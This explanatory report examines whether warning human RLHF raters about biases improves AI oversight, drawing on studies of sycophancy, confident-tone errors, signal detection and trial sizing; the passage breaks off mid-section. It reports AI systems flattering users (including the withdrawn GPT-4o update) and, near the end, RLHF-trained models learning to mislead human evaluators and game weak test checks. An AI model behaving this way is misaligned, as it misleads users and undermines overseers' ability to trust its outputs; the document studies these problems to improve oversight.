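# Does Warning Human Raters About Their Biases Improve AI Oversight?

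## What raters and overseers do, and where bias enters

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its answers. A rater, whom a company pays to score or compare AI outputs, reads two answers to the same question and records which is better. A second model learns to predict these choices, and the developer then trains the main model to produce answers that the second model predicts raters will prefer. RLHF helped turn systems that only continue a text into assistants that answer questions.

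Training on human ratings passes on the raters' weaknesses along with their judgement. People tend to favour answers that are confident, long or flattering, and a model trained on their choices learns to give such answers. The best-known result is sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter users even when the users are wrong. One response is to warn raters, which here means telling them, before or during a judgement, that a named bias or influence may distort it. Anyone who runs or audits a rating programme has a practical interest in whether warnings make ratings more accurate and how they compare with more expensive remedies.

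### From a rating to a trained model

A language model first learns from a large body of text to predict the next word. Developers use human ratings in the next stage, called post-training. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says in its notice on model training that during this stage the model writes several responses to a prompt, and human reviewers evaluate them for qualities such as helpfulness, safety and accuracy.

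OpenAI used an influential early version of the pipeline to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the company selected about 40 contractors with a screening test, trained them, gave them detailed written instructions, and answered their questions in a shared chat room. The contractors first wrote model answers, which the language model learned to imitate. They then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, and each pair gives a preference label, a rater's record of which of two answers is better. OpenAI used these labels to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score that predicts how raters would judge it. In the last step, the language model answered about 31,000 further prompts, the reward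 model scored the answers, and a learning algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely. This step used the reward model's scores in place of human labels.

The work has since grown. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), an article for the news site 404 Media, describes hundreds of OpenAI contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations. A contractor reads the user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, then rates and critiques a set of answers. One aim is to reduce ChatGPT's sycophancy, a fault that human ratings can cause.

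Warning raters about their biases can only affect the labels that people make, and it is unclear how much of the training signal still comes from people. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that nobody outside the companies knows the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models. Some of the data counted as human also comes from AI. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported that several contractors had lost their jobs for handing the work to an AI.

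### A wrong belief on its way through the pipeline

Suppose a user writes that antibiotics will shorten a cold and asks how to persuade a doctor to prescribe some. One answer accepts the claim and offers tactful phrases. The other explains that viruses cause colds and antibiotics do not act on viruses. The first answer is friendlier and does what the user asked, so the rater picks it.

The label records which answer the rater chose but not why. It also doesn't show that the answer is correct because, as Lambert points out, the rater only has to prefer it to the alternative, and both may be wrong. Some developers let raters indicate on an eight-point scale how strongly they prefer an answer, then reduce the rating to a binary choice before training.

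The reward model turns many such choices into scores. Under the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends on the difference between their scores, $r_A$ and $r_B$:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If 60% of raters choose the agreeing answer, the formula fits their choices when that answer scores higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Training then pushes the main model towards high scores, while a penalty of strength λ keeps it close to its earlier behaviour. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses an idealised case in which the trained model gives each answer its original probability multiplied by $e^{r/\lambda}$, where $r$ is the answer's score, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

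In a hypothetical example, a model agreed with the mistaken user 20% of the time before this training, all agreeing answers are treated as alike, and λ is 0.2. The odds of agreement start at 1 to 4 and grow by a factor of about 7.6, so the trained model agrees about 65% of the time. If only 40% of raters had chosen the agreeing answer, rather than 60%, the trained model would agree about 3% of the time. Because training amplifies the raters' preference in either direction, a remedy that moved them from slightly favouring the agreeing answer to slightly favouring the correction would change the model's rate of agreement by much more than 20 percentage points.

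Shapira and colleagues show that training can make a model agree more or less, depending on the average log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer to the correct one across all pairs. This result assumes weak training pressure and a reward model that fits the raters' choices exactly. In real data, a few pairs in which nearly every rater rejects the agreeing answer can outweigh many in which a small majority prefers it.

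The same researchers tested the mechanism on public reward models. They used factual questions that each included a wrong suggestion from a user. For each question, a model wrote 64 answers endorsing the mistake and 64 correcting it, and the reward models scored all 128. The reward models favoured the corrections on most questions, but on roughly 30–40% the agreeing answers scored higher on average. The researchers then generated several candidate answers and kept the one with the highest score, a simple substitute for training. As the number of candidates grew, agreement became more common on the questions where it had scored higher and rarer on the others. Because the experiment tested reward models and not people, it does not show how much of the preference for agreement came from raters.

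Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why a rater might prefer the agreeing answer. The rater may know it is wrong but still favour it because it feels supportive and spares the user embarrassment. Or the rater may share the user's mistake and believe the answer is true. A warning against flattery might help the rater who knows better, but a rater who also believes that antibiotics work for colds won't recognise the answer as flattery and needs the medical fact.

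### Reviewing a system in use

An overseer reviews an AI system's outputs or decisions in use and can reject them. For example, a bank employee might check an AI system's advice to refuse a loan. Overseers often see a single proposal, with no alternative to compare it with, and must decide whether to accept it. If the bank employee wrongly approves the refusal, the mistake harms that applicant. A rater's mistake does no direct harm, but it enters the training data and can affect the answers other people receive.

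People who test a model before its release have a role between rater and overseer, and their judgement can be right and still have no effect. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and three days later began to withdraw it because it flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's early assessment that the update's changes together probably weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. One of those changes added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which can favour agreeable answers.

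Before the launch, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, though no one explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. Test users liked the update, and OpenAI launched it. The feedback clicks came from ordinary users, who follow no rating guide, so the episode is weak evidence about paid raters and better evidence about pre-launch review. A warning about sycophancy might have helped the testers name what they sensed, but it was OpenAI that decided to discount their doubts.

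### Bias, random error and taste

A bias is a systematic shift in judgement caused by a feature that should not count. Random errors, such as a tired rater clicking the wrong button, sometimes favour the longer answer and sometimes the shorter, so they largely cancel over thousands of labels, while a bias does not. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) gives an illustrative example in which something shifts raters' preferences by 15 percentage points in a fifth of the labels. The overall preference then shifts by 3 points, however many labels the company buys. The paper is concerned with bias from strain among raters, which remains a hypothesis, but the same arithmetic applies to any bias that raters share.

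Agreement among raters, a common check on quality, does not expose a bias that the raters share. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, which Ouyang and colleagues considered quite high. The rate could well have been higher if a confident tone had misled every contractor. To find a shared bias, a programme needs to include some items whose correct ratings are known independently, and to check both how many wrong answers raters approve and whether they can still tell good answers from bad.

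Raters also disagree because their tastes differ. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several raters had judged each pair of answers. Excluding pairs where no rater had more than a slight preference, raters disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. The researchers then read samples of these disagreements and found that the amount of detail in the answers played a part in 38% and 44% of them, while errors played a part in only 14% and 24%. In one case, raters were split between a 356-word answer and a 53-word answer to the question of whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift.

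Whether a preference for long answers is a bias therefore depends on which features the rating standard counts. Under the OpenAI instruction guide that Cox quotes, style should be "clear, natural and appropriately warm", so a rater who credits warmth under style is following instructions, but is biased if the warmth of the antibiotics answer raises its mark for accuracy. This makes a good warning hard to write, because raters told only that long or friendly answers are suspect may start to mark down answers that are long for good reason.

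Raters sometimes have no settled view for a bias to distort, and they may read the same instruction differently. A warning about bias fixes neither problem. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on sixty years of behavioural research in which people answered questions on which they had no opinion, and gave different answers when asked again. Instructions can also be ambiguous, since "helpful" can mean informative to one rater and emotionally supportive to another. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from a dataset of harm judgements, the majority verdict changed on 18.6% of the prompts, so the inconsistencies had not cancelled out. They propose giving less weight to answers with no stable view behind them, and rewriting the question where the wording is at fault.

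### Five remedies, and the appeal of a warning

Programme managers who find a bias have five broad kinds of remedy:

- A warning names the influence, such as flattery, and leaves raters to resist it as best they can.
- A prescribed procedure tells raters what to do, for instance to check every factual claim before choosing an answer.
- Training lets raters practise on examples and shows them where they went wrong.
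- Pay and accountability give raters a reason to take care, through a bonus for accurate ratings or a duty to justify them to someone.
- Changes to the task or the labels alter what raters see, or what the developer does with their ratings afterwards, for instance by hiding the user's opinion or correcting the scores for length.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mostly suggests changing the task and the labels to counter raters' preference for long answers and for fluent but wrong ones. It lists length-controlled evaluation and separate style labels for the first problem, and fact-checking and expert labels for the second. Another such change would be to have someone other than the prompt's writer rate the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this would reduce sycophancy, since a separate rater is less likely to share the writer's misconception, but they did not test it.

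Most of these remedies take money and time. Lambert puts the price of a smaller contract for preference data at about $500,000, with the data delivered over about six weeks, and notes that buyers must book work in fields such as mathematics and coding weeks ahead. Hiring experts to check facts, or a second group of raters to separate prompt-writing from rating, would add to the cost. A warning adds a sentence or two to instructions the company already has to write. It needs no new tools, and a manager can send it to every contractor on the same day. It also appears to fill a gap, because Lambert observes that companies often don't think to include sycophancy in the criteria they give raters.

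## How to measure whether a rater's judgement has improved

Even though a warning is easy to send, its effect should be checked. The simplest check is whether raters now choose fewer flattering or long answers, but a drop doesn't by itself show that their judgement has improved. Some raters may have learned to see which answers are wrong, while others may have grown wary of anything friendly, including friendly answers that are right.

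### Three ways to find a bias

A gold item is a test item whose correct rating is already known, either from experts or from an objective check such as running a piece of code. In *Consistency of Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors*, Borman (1977) had 14 experts rate videotapes of people performing two jobs. The experts agreed so closely (a median correlation of .97) that Borman treated their average ratings as true scores and compared 146 students' ratings against them. Students' accuracy on one job correlated only moderately with their accuracy on the other (.46), and students who were lenient on one job were not consistently lenient on the other. A programme that covers both medical answers and code therefore needs gold items for each. Experts can share a bias just as raters can, so close agreement among them is weaker proof than an objective check.

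Gold items with errors in them can be hard to produce. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper from an institute that is developing a commercial test of AI skills, reports that a model refused to state a falsehood about the test materials and sometimes explained why, which gave away the trap. The test's designers instead used code to insert errors after the model had replied. They copied two common faults of machine-written summaries, omissions and claims that the source does not contain.

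Matched pairs are two answers that differ mainly in one feature. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, built such pairs for length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. A language model rewrote an answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewritten versions so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. The matching is imperfect. In one example, the short answer says that exercise is good for the heart, muscles and stress, while the long one also recommends at least 30 minutes a day and mentions cortisol. A rater who prefers the long version may be rewarding the extra information.

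The third method, regression, needs no special items. It uses ordinary preference labels to estimate how strongly each feature of an answer, such as its length, predicts the rater's choice. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) applied this to Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two models' answers, and found that length influenced votes more than any other style feature. Such estimates can be unstable. *RSI Arena* (2026), which used a similar method, estimated the coefficient for length at 0.17 in one stage of voting and 0.39 in another, and the 95% interval for the lower figure included zero.

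One formula connects the three methods. It adds a bias term to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma(\Delta q + \beta\,\Delta x), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here Δq is how much better answer *a* is than answer *b*, Δx is how much more of some irrelevant feature *a* has, and β is the strength of the raters' bias towards that feature. On gold items, the analyst knows which answer is better, and therefore the sign of Δq. In matched pairs, Δq is close to zero, so the analyst can calculate β directly from the raters' choices. A 60% preference for the flattering version again gives a β of about 0.41.

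Regression estimates β from everyday work, but the estimate can count quality as bias. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined a sample of training data in which people chose the answer with list formatting 65.5% of the time when only one of the two had it. Raters may like lists, or the answers with lists may have been better. Unless the analyst has a separate measure of quality, the estimate of β will include part of Δq. The same problem affects what remains after the adjustment. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of votes on a French site, cautions that a model's score after controlling for presentation does not reflect skill alone. Developers can also use these estimates to correct labels, but a trial of a warning needs them only as a measurement.

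### How a warning can overshoot

In the antibiotics example, the correct answer contradicts the user and the other answer agrees. Suppose the irrelevant feature is agreement with the user, the correct answer is better by one unit (Δq = 1), and β is 1.4. Raters then choose the correct answer with probability σ(1 − 1.4), or 40%. A warning that lowered β to 0.4 would raise this to 65%.

Users are often right, though. If the user had written that antibiotics do nothing for a cold, the correct answer would agree with the user, and the bias would favor it. The table shows the share of raters who choose the correct answer in each case, with the quality gap fixed at one unit.

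| Strength of bias (β) | User is wrong | User is right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 (no warning) | 40% | 92% | 66% |
| 0.4 (bias reduced) | 65% | 80% | 72% |
| 0 (bias removed) | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| −1.5 (bias reversed) | 92% | 38% | 65% |

The last row shows overcorrection, which means adjusting for a bias so much that the judgement errs in the opposite direction. The warning has made raters so wary of agreement that correct answers usually lose when they agree with the user. A test that contained only mistaken users would show accuracy rising from 40% to 92%, even though average accuracy has fallen slightly.

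The table also shows that a perfect warning, which removes the bias entirely, raises average accuracy by only seven points if the two kinds of user are equally common, because the raters still respond weakly to quality. Suppose the raters instead received the medical facts, and this doubled the effect of the quality gap while β stayed at 1.4. They would choose the correct answer 65% of the time when the user was wrong and 97% when the user was right, an average of 81%. The moderate warning also gives 65% when the user is wrong, so the difference between it and the facts appears only when the user is right.

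### Discernment or suspicion?

A rater who compares two answers has to choose one, so general distrust of AI can't change the result unless the rater distrusts one answer more than the other. An overseer who sees a single output, or a rater who approves answers one at a time, can act on that distrust by rejecting more outputs. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed in the 1950s to study judgements based on uncertain evidence, separates this caution from skill at telling good outputs from bad ones.

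The theory assumes that each answer gives the rater an impression of how likely it is to be right. Right answers give stronger impressions on average, but the two groups overlap, and the rater approves every answer whose impression passes some threshold. Discrimination, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two groups' averages in standard deviations. The threshold, c, is zero when it lies midway between the averages, negative for a rater who approves readily and positive for a strict one. If H is the share of right answers that the rater approves and F is the share of wrong ones, which is the false positive rate, then

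$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

The function z converts a share into standard deviations on the normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.85) is about 1.04.

The table shows a hypothetical rater who approves 85% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, and two ways a warning might change those rates. Both changes cut the false positive rate from 50% to 31%. The last two columns give overall accuracy when half of the answers are right and when 90% are.

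| Rater | Approves right answers | Approves wrong answers | d′ | c | Accuracy, 50% right | Accuracy, 90% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwarned | 85% | 50% | 1.04 | −0.52 | 67.5% | 81.5% |
| Merely suspicious | 70% | 31% | 1.02 | −0.01 | 69.5% | 69.9% |
| More discerning | 85% | 31% | 1.53 | −0.27 | 77.0% | 83.4% |

The suspicious rater is no better than before at telling right answers from wrong ones, and has only raised the threshold for accepting an answer. This slightly improves accuracy in a test where half of the answers are wrong, but lowers it by more than 11 points in a job where 90% are right. The break-even point is about 56% right answers, so a test with an artificially high share of errors can make a warning look useful when it does harm in ordinary work.

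Accuracy alone is also a poor guide when most answers are right. If 90% are right, someone who approved everything unread would score 90% and beat all three raters while catching no errors. Programmes need to report H and F separately, then decide how much each kind of mistake matters. Out of 1,000 answers of which 900 are right, the suspicious rater catches 19 more wrong answers than the unwarned rater but rejects 135 more right ones. The added suspicion is worthwhile only if approving a wrong answer does at least seven times as much harm as rejecting a right one, which may be true for drug doses but probably isn't for holiday tips.

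*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives a formula for how strong the evidence against an answer should be before a reviewer rejects it. If 90% of answers are right and missing an error is as bad as raising a false alarm, the reviewer should reject an answer only when the evidence is at least nine times as likely to appear with a wrong answer as with a right one. If missing an error is nine times as bad, the evidence only has to be at least as likely to appear with a wrong answer. The paper also notes that raters can do well on a test that scores only caught errors by being more suspicious, and recommends including true but surprising statements alongside the false ones.

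Research on misinformation shows that people can appear to judge better when they have only become more suspicious. The browser game *Bad News* teaches players to recognise misinformation by having them spread it. In its first evaluation, players rated fake headlines as less reliable after the game than before. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, reviewed analyses that separate discrimination, the ability to tell true headlines from fake ones, from the threshold for judging a headline fake. In most of the studies, the game did not clearly improve discrimination, and it often made players more sceptical of both true and fake headlines.

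One study of 1,002 people in India found a clear improvement, but everyone judged one set of headlines before the game and another after it, so the second set may just have been easier. When Seabrooke and colleagues swapped the sets for about half of 150 new Indian participants, discrimination did not improve. Their experiment could have missed a very small effect, and each set had only two true headlines. The participants judged news rather than AI answers, but any before-and-after test of raters can mistake an easier second set for better judgement.

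Instruction can improve discrimination. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) gave 32 US government analysts a 30-minute lesson on telling AI-generated images from photographs. Accuracy rose by 9 percentage points from 72%. Most of the gain came from real photographs, on which accuracy rose by 14 points, so the lesson had not just made the analysts more suspicious. Several earlier courses had improved the detection of fakes but made people worse at recognising real images. The analysts were professionals judging material related to their work, so they resemble paid raters more than players of an online game do, although images offer different clues from text.

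In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose signal detection as a framework for human oversight of AI. The measurement can be more precise when the overseer makes a decision before seeing the AI's advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts only cases where the person's first decision differed from the AI's, and compares how often people then accept correct and incorrect advice. Cases of initial agreement would add little information, because the person would probably have made the same decision without the AI.

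### Why fewer visible errors do not prove better ratings

Gold items are expensive, so a manager may prefer to look for signs of bad rating in the labels, such as a rater who always picks the longer answer or gives everything four out of five. Psychologists who studied ratings of people did the same. They counted instances of halo (letting one overall impression influence the marks for separate qualities), leniency, and range restriction (bunching the marks together), and treated a low count as a sign of accuracy.

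Murphy and Balzer (1989), in *Rater Errors and Rating Accuracy*, tested whether measures of rater error indicate accuracy by pooling ten studies with 1,096 participants. The average correlation between the error measures and measures of accuracy was .05, or almost no relationship. Even at the 90th percentile, after statistical corrections, it was only .11, and they found no conditions under which the error measures worked better. They advised against using them as an indirect guide to accuracy.

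A pattern that looks like a rating error may be accurate. Some people are good at most parts of their job, and a rater who gives them high marks throughout is right. *Rating Delay and Rating Outcomes in Laboratory-based Performance Evaluations* calls this "true halo" and concludes that error measures cannot always serve as measures of inaccuracy. Likewise, an AI answer with correct facts may also be clear and complete, so similar marks for all three qualities need not be a fault. In that case, a rater who spread the marks out to look careful would make them less accurate.

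A visible error can also disappear without any gain in judgement. A rater who chose between answers by coin toss would show no preference for length or flattery, but would also show no ability to recognise a correct answer. The ten studies predate modern AI, and the exact correlation may differ for raters of AI answers, but this rater would pass a bias audit in any field. This matters as much for warnings as for error training, which teaches raters to avoid named rating errors.

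### Designing a trial

To test whether a warning works, a programme should randomly assign raters to receive it or not. If it randomised answers instead, each rater would see some with the warning and some without, and would still remember the warning when judging the latter. A third group could receive a neutral message of the same length, such as a reminder to read both answers fully, because any message from a manager may make people more careful for a while. Seabrooke and colleagues recommend a control group of this kind, which sees the same material without the instruction under test. Kamali and colleagues had no such group. They swapped the sets of images between participants, but every analyst took the course, so practice at judging images may account for part of the gain.

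Raters should not know the hypothesis. If they learn that the study concerns flattery, they may look for it more than they normally would. The warning gives some of this away, but the programme can still conceal which answers are tests and that other raters received different instructions. To do this honestly, it can tell all raters that their work includes unmarked quality checks. The trial should also use real tasks at the usual pay and pace. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that people often adjust their labels when they believe the labels will train an AI, so laboratory results may not hold in production.

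The test must include harmless answers that have the feature raters were warned about. For a warning about flattery, it needs both friendly and plain answers, with right and wrong ones of each kind. The friendly, right answers show whether raters overcorrect by marking them down for being friendly, and the plain, wrong ones show whether looking for flattery makes raters miss other mistakes. Each group of raters should judge the same mixture. If the programme tests raters both before and after the warning, it should swap the two sets of answers for half of them.

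The programme should test raters on the day of the warning and again some weeks later, without a reminder. The later test should cover kinds of error that the warning did not mention, such as an invented source or a missing side effect. The accuracy of Borman's students on one job only moderately predicted their accuracy on the other, which is a reason not to assume that an improvement will spread to other kinds of error.

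### How many raters the trial needs

Small trials often miss real effects. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), which deals with tests of AI models, recommends working out in advance how many questions an experiment needs in order to detect an effect of a given size, and the same reasoning applies to raters. Suppose that the aim is to detect a fall in the false positive rate from 50% to 40%, with an 80% chance of success if the fall is real and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. The usual formula gives the number of independent judgements of wrong answers in each group:

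$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.6]}{(0.5 - 0.4)^2} \approx 384$$

Judgements by the same rater are not independent, because a rater who is lenient on one answer is likely to be lenient on others. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike one rater's judgements are compared with those of different raters. If each rater judges *m* wrong answers, the trial needs 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ times as many judgements as it would if they were independent. With 40 wrong answers per rater and a correlation of 0.1, it needs 4.9 times as many, which is about 1,880 judgements, or 48 raters, in each group.

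Giving each rater more work does little to reduce the number of raters needed. With a correlation of 0.1, each group would still need 43 raters if everyone judged 80 wrong answers instead of 40, and no amount of extra work could bring the number below 39. The correlation matters more. With 40 answers per rater, each group needs 29 raters if the correlation is 0.05 and 85 if it is 0.2. A programme should therefore estimate the correlation from past labels, which requires a record of who made each one. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that the preference datasets available to outside analysts do not reliably include this information.

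Judgements of the same question also resemble one another. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a study of medical sycophancy, allowed for this when choosing how many answers two people should check, because its answers came in groups that shared a question and a false claim. *AMEL* (2026), which examined AI judges, found a correlation of 0.066 between judgements of the same item, which made 8,387 observations equivalent to about 870 independent ones. The correlation may differ for human raters, but the remedy is still to use many different questions. If every rater sees the same 40 wrong answers, the trial shows only whether the warning works on those 40.

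Showing that a warning does no harm can take more raters than showing that it helps. Detecting a drop in the approval of right answers from 85% to 70%, as with the suspicious rater above, takes only about 118 independent judgements per group. Detecting a drop from 85% to 80% takes about 900, or 111 raters judging 40 right answers each at the same correlation. Yet when 90% of answers are right, that five-point drop lowers accuracy by almost as much as a 50-point cut in the false positive rate would raise it. A trial with 48 raters per group that reports "no significant loss" may have been too small to detect one.

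Individual scores are less certain still. For the unwarned rater in the example, a test with 40 right and 40 wrong answers gives a d′ of 1.04 with a margin of error of about 0.6 either way, wider than the gap between that rater and the more discerning one. The trial can compare groups, but one such test is too imprecise for a manager to decide who has improved. Short tests also produce perfect scores, for which d′ is infinite. Analysts usually avoid this by counting 40 approvals out of 40 as 39.5.

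For matched pairs, Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a rule for sample size: detecting a preference with 90% probability takes about 2.63/δ² judgements, where δ is the preference's distance from an even split. If raters choose the flattering version 56% of the time, δ is 0.06 and the rule requires 731 judgements. By the same rule, the 100 pairs per feature that Bharadwaj and colleagues used can reliably detect only preferences of about 66% or more, so an audit of that size could miss a moderate bias. Lee suggests first estimating δ from a pilot of 30 to 100 judgements, but this estimate is rough, since a result of 56% from 50 judgements is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 42% to 70%.

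### From better labels to a better model

When raters' labels are used to train a model, a further step is to train a separate reward model on each group's labels, using the same prompts and the same number of labels, and compare the results. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did something similar with a simple computer game in which a vehicle collects coins and drives to a goal. They randomly assigned people to different lessons on how to compare two routes, trained a reward function on each group's choices, and checked how well a simulated driver performed with it.

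One lesson taught people to compare the points that each route had earned, and another taught them to compare how far each route fell short of the best possible decisions. Both changed people's choices as intended. Labels from people taught the second lesson also led to better driving than labels from an untaught group, while labels from people taught the first led to comparatively poor driving. When the researchers taught people in one game and tested them in another, only the first lesson still changed their choices. Each lesson had only ten people, and judging routes in a game with known scores is far simpler than judging an essay. Even so, the experiment shows that labels can change as intended without producing a better model.

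A programme could compare reward models for sycophancy by adapting the test that Shapira and colleagues ran on public reward models. The user was wrong in every question in that test, so a reward model that penalised all agreement would pass. The programme would need to add questions in which the user is right, and check that the reward model gives the higher score to the answer that agrees with the user.

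## How far raters are swayed by confident, long and flattering answers

Confidence has the clearest effect of the three. Raters overlook more factual errors when an answer sounds confident, and training a model to win human approval can make its wrong answers harder to catch. The evidence on length and flattery is weaker, and in one controlled comparison raters usually preferred the shorter answer. None of the researchers whose experiments follow warned raters about these biases, so their results show the size of the problem but not whether a warning would reduce it.

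### Errors in a confident tone

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had five language models, including Llama 2 13B Chat and Falcon 40B, summarise news articles, describe products and answer how-to questions. They gave the models hidden instructions to sound authoritative or cautious, or to use complex or simple language. Some answers had no style instruction. Paid raters from Prolific, a website that recruits people for research, then marked the errors in 1,500 answers. The raters were asked to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers also checked 300 answers themselves, about 60 in each style, to estimate how many errors there really were.

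| Tone of the answer | Marked factually wrong by raters | Marked factually wrong by researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

If the researchers' sample was typical, the raters caught at most 57% of the wrong answers written in the cautious tone, 21% in the ordinary tone and 9% in the authoritative one. These are upper limits because some of the raters' marks may have been false alarms. But the study combined several raters' marks by majority, so individual raters may have caught errors not counted in these figures.

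Sixty answers per style are too few to estimate the true error rates precisely, and the researchers knew what they were testing when they checked them. The raters' marks cover a larger set of answers and show the same pattern. Raters found errors three times as often in cautious answers as in authoritative ones, although the cautious answers, which tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, were if anything more accurate. Complex language had no such effect. Raters marked 4.4% of the complex answers and 5.1% of the simple ones as factually wrong.

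A rater's general impression of an answer also affected the search for errors. In an earlier part of the study, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters an answer that the model had written for a different prompt. Raters marked these answers as factually wrong more often, even though irrelevance doesn't make facts less true and the instructions asked raters to judge facts regardless of the request. Psychologists had already found this halo effect in ratings of people, and it could also lead raters to mark fewer errors in confident answers.

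When a separate group gave each answer an overall mark from 1 to 5, factual errors lowered the mark much less than a refusal to answer did. Marks also rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68), but this doesn't show that assertiveness raised the marks, since good answers may sound more assured.

Some raters gave an overall score after going through a list of possible errors, while others gave one without seeing the list. The scores of those who had seen the list were more closely related to the errors that raters had marked. Psychologists call this priming, where an earlier task makes some considerations more prominent in a later judgement. The result suggests that a few lines of instruction can change what raters weigh. But experts had not confirmed the marked errors, so the closer relationship does not show that the list helped anyone find more real mistakes.

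### Agreement with the user

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, used existing labels to check whether raters prefer answers that agree with the user. The data were 15,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful answer. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's views. The researchers then used regression to estimate each feature's effect on raters' choices, with the other features held equal.

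Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which answer raters preferred, though not always the best. Its effect was modest, as no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. Truthfulness also improved an answer's chance. Users are often right, so part of the apparent preference for agreement may be a preference for correctness that GPT-4's truthfulness label missed.

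A later study at Meta, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), dealt with this problem by separating justified from unjustified agreement. It used a language model to grade whether a user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. The study applied this grader to the Anthropic dataset, votes from Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators in five countries. The table gives the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable minus the share in which it was less agreeable, in percentage points.

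| Dataset | All pairs | User makes a valid factual claim | User makes an invalid moral or interpersonal claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic crowdworkers | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena voters | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment annotators | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Excluding ties, which were common, the Anthropic crowdworkers and the Chatbot Arena voters each chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time, and the Community Alignment annotators about 52%. Much of this preference was reasonable, because raters also favoured agreement when the user was right. Only the Chatbot Arena voters strongly favoured agreement with users who were wrong on a moral or interpersonal matter.

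Those voters judged answers to their own questions. The crowdworkers, who are closer to the raters that companies hire, judged as if they had written the requests. The contrast fits the conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that sycophancy would fall if someone other than the prompt's writer rated the answers, but the support is weak because the datasets also differ in topics, models and instructions. Anthropic's dataset dates from 2022, so its raters compared answers from far weaker models than today's.

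Raters can be persuaded of a user's false belief even when they have no stake in it. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and showed crowdworkers two replies to each. One reply corrected the user and explained why, and the other defended the misconception. The defence was the one that a reward model scored highest out of 4,096 attempts. Five people judged each pair without internet access. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to recognise. The researchers had instructed the model to argue for the falsehood, so the experiment shows how raters cope with deliberate persuasion but not how often they meet it in normal work.

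### When training makes errors harder to catch

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether a model would become more misleading without being told to deceive. They used two small models: Llama 2 7B, which chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and DeepSeek-Coder 7B, which wrote programs to solve programming problems. The researchers took the correct reading answers from people who had worked without a time limit, and they checked each program with a full set of tests, 34 on average.

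They then trained the models with rewards that imitated human approval. One reading model learned from a reward model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and another from a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes. The researchers had too few human judgements of code to train a reward model for it. In a pilot, people had mostly checked programs by running two or three simple tests, so the researchers imitated this by rewarding the coding model whenever its program passed the two easiest tests. This reward correlated with raters' verdicts almost as strongly as one rater's verdicts did with another's (0.59 against 0.63).

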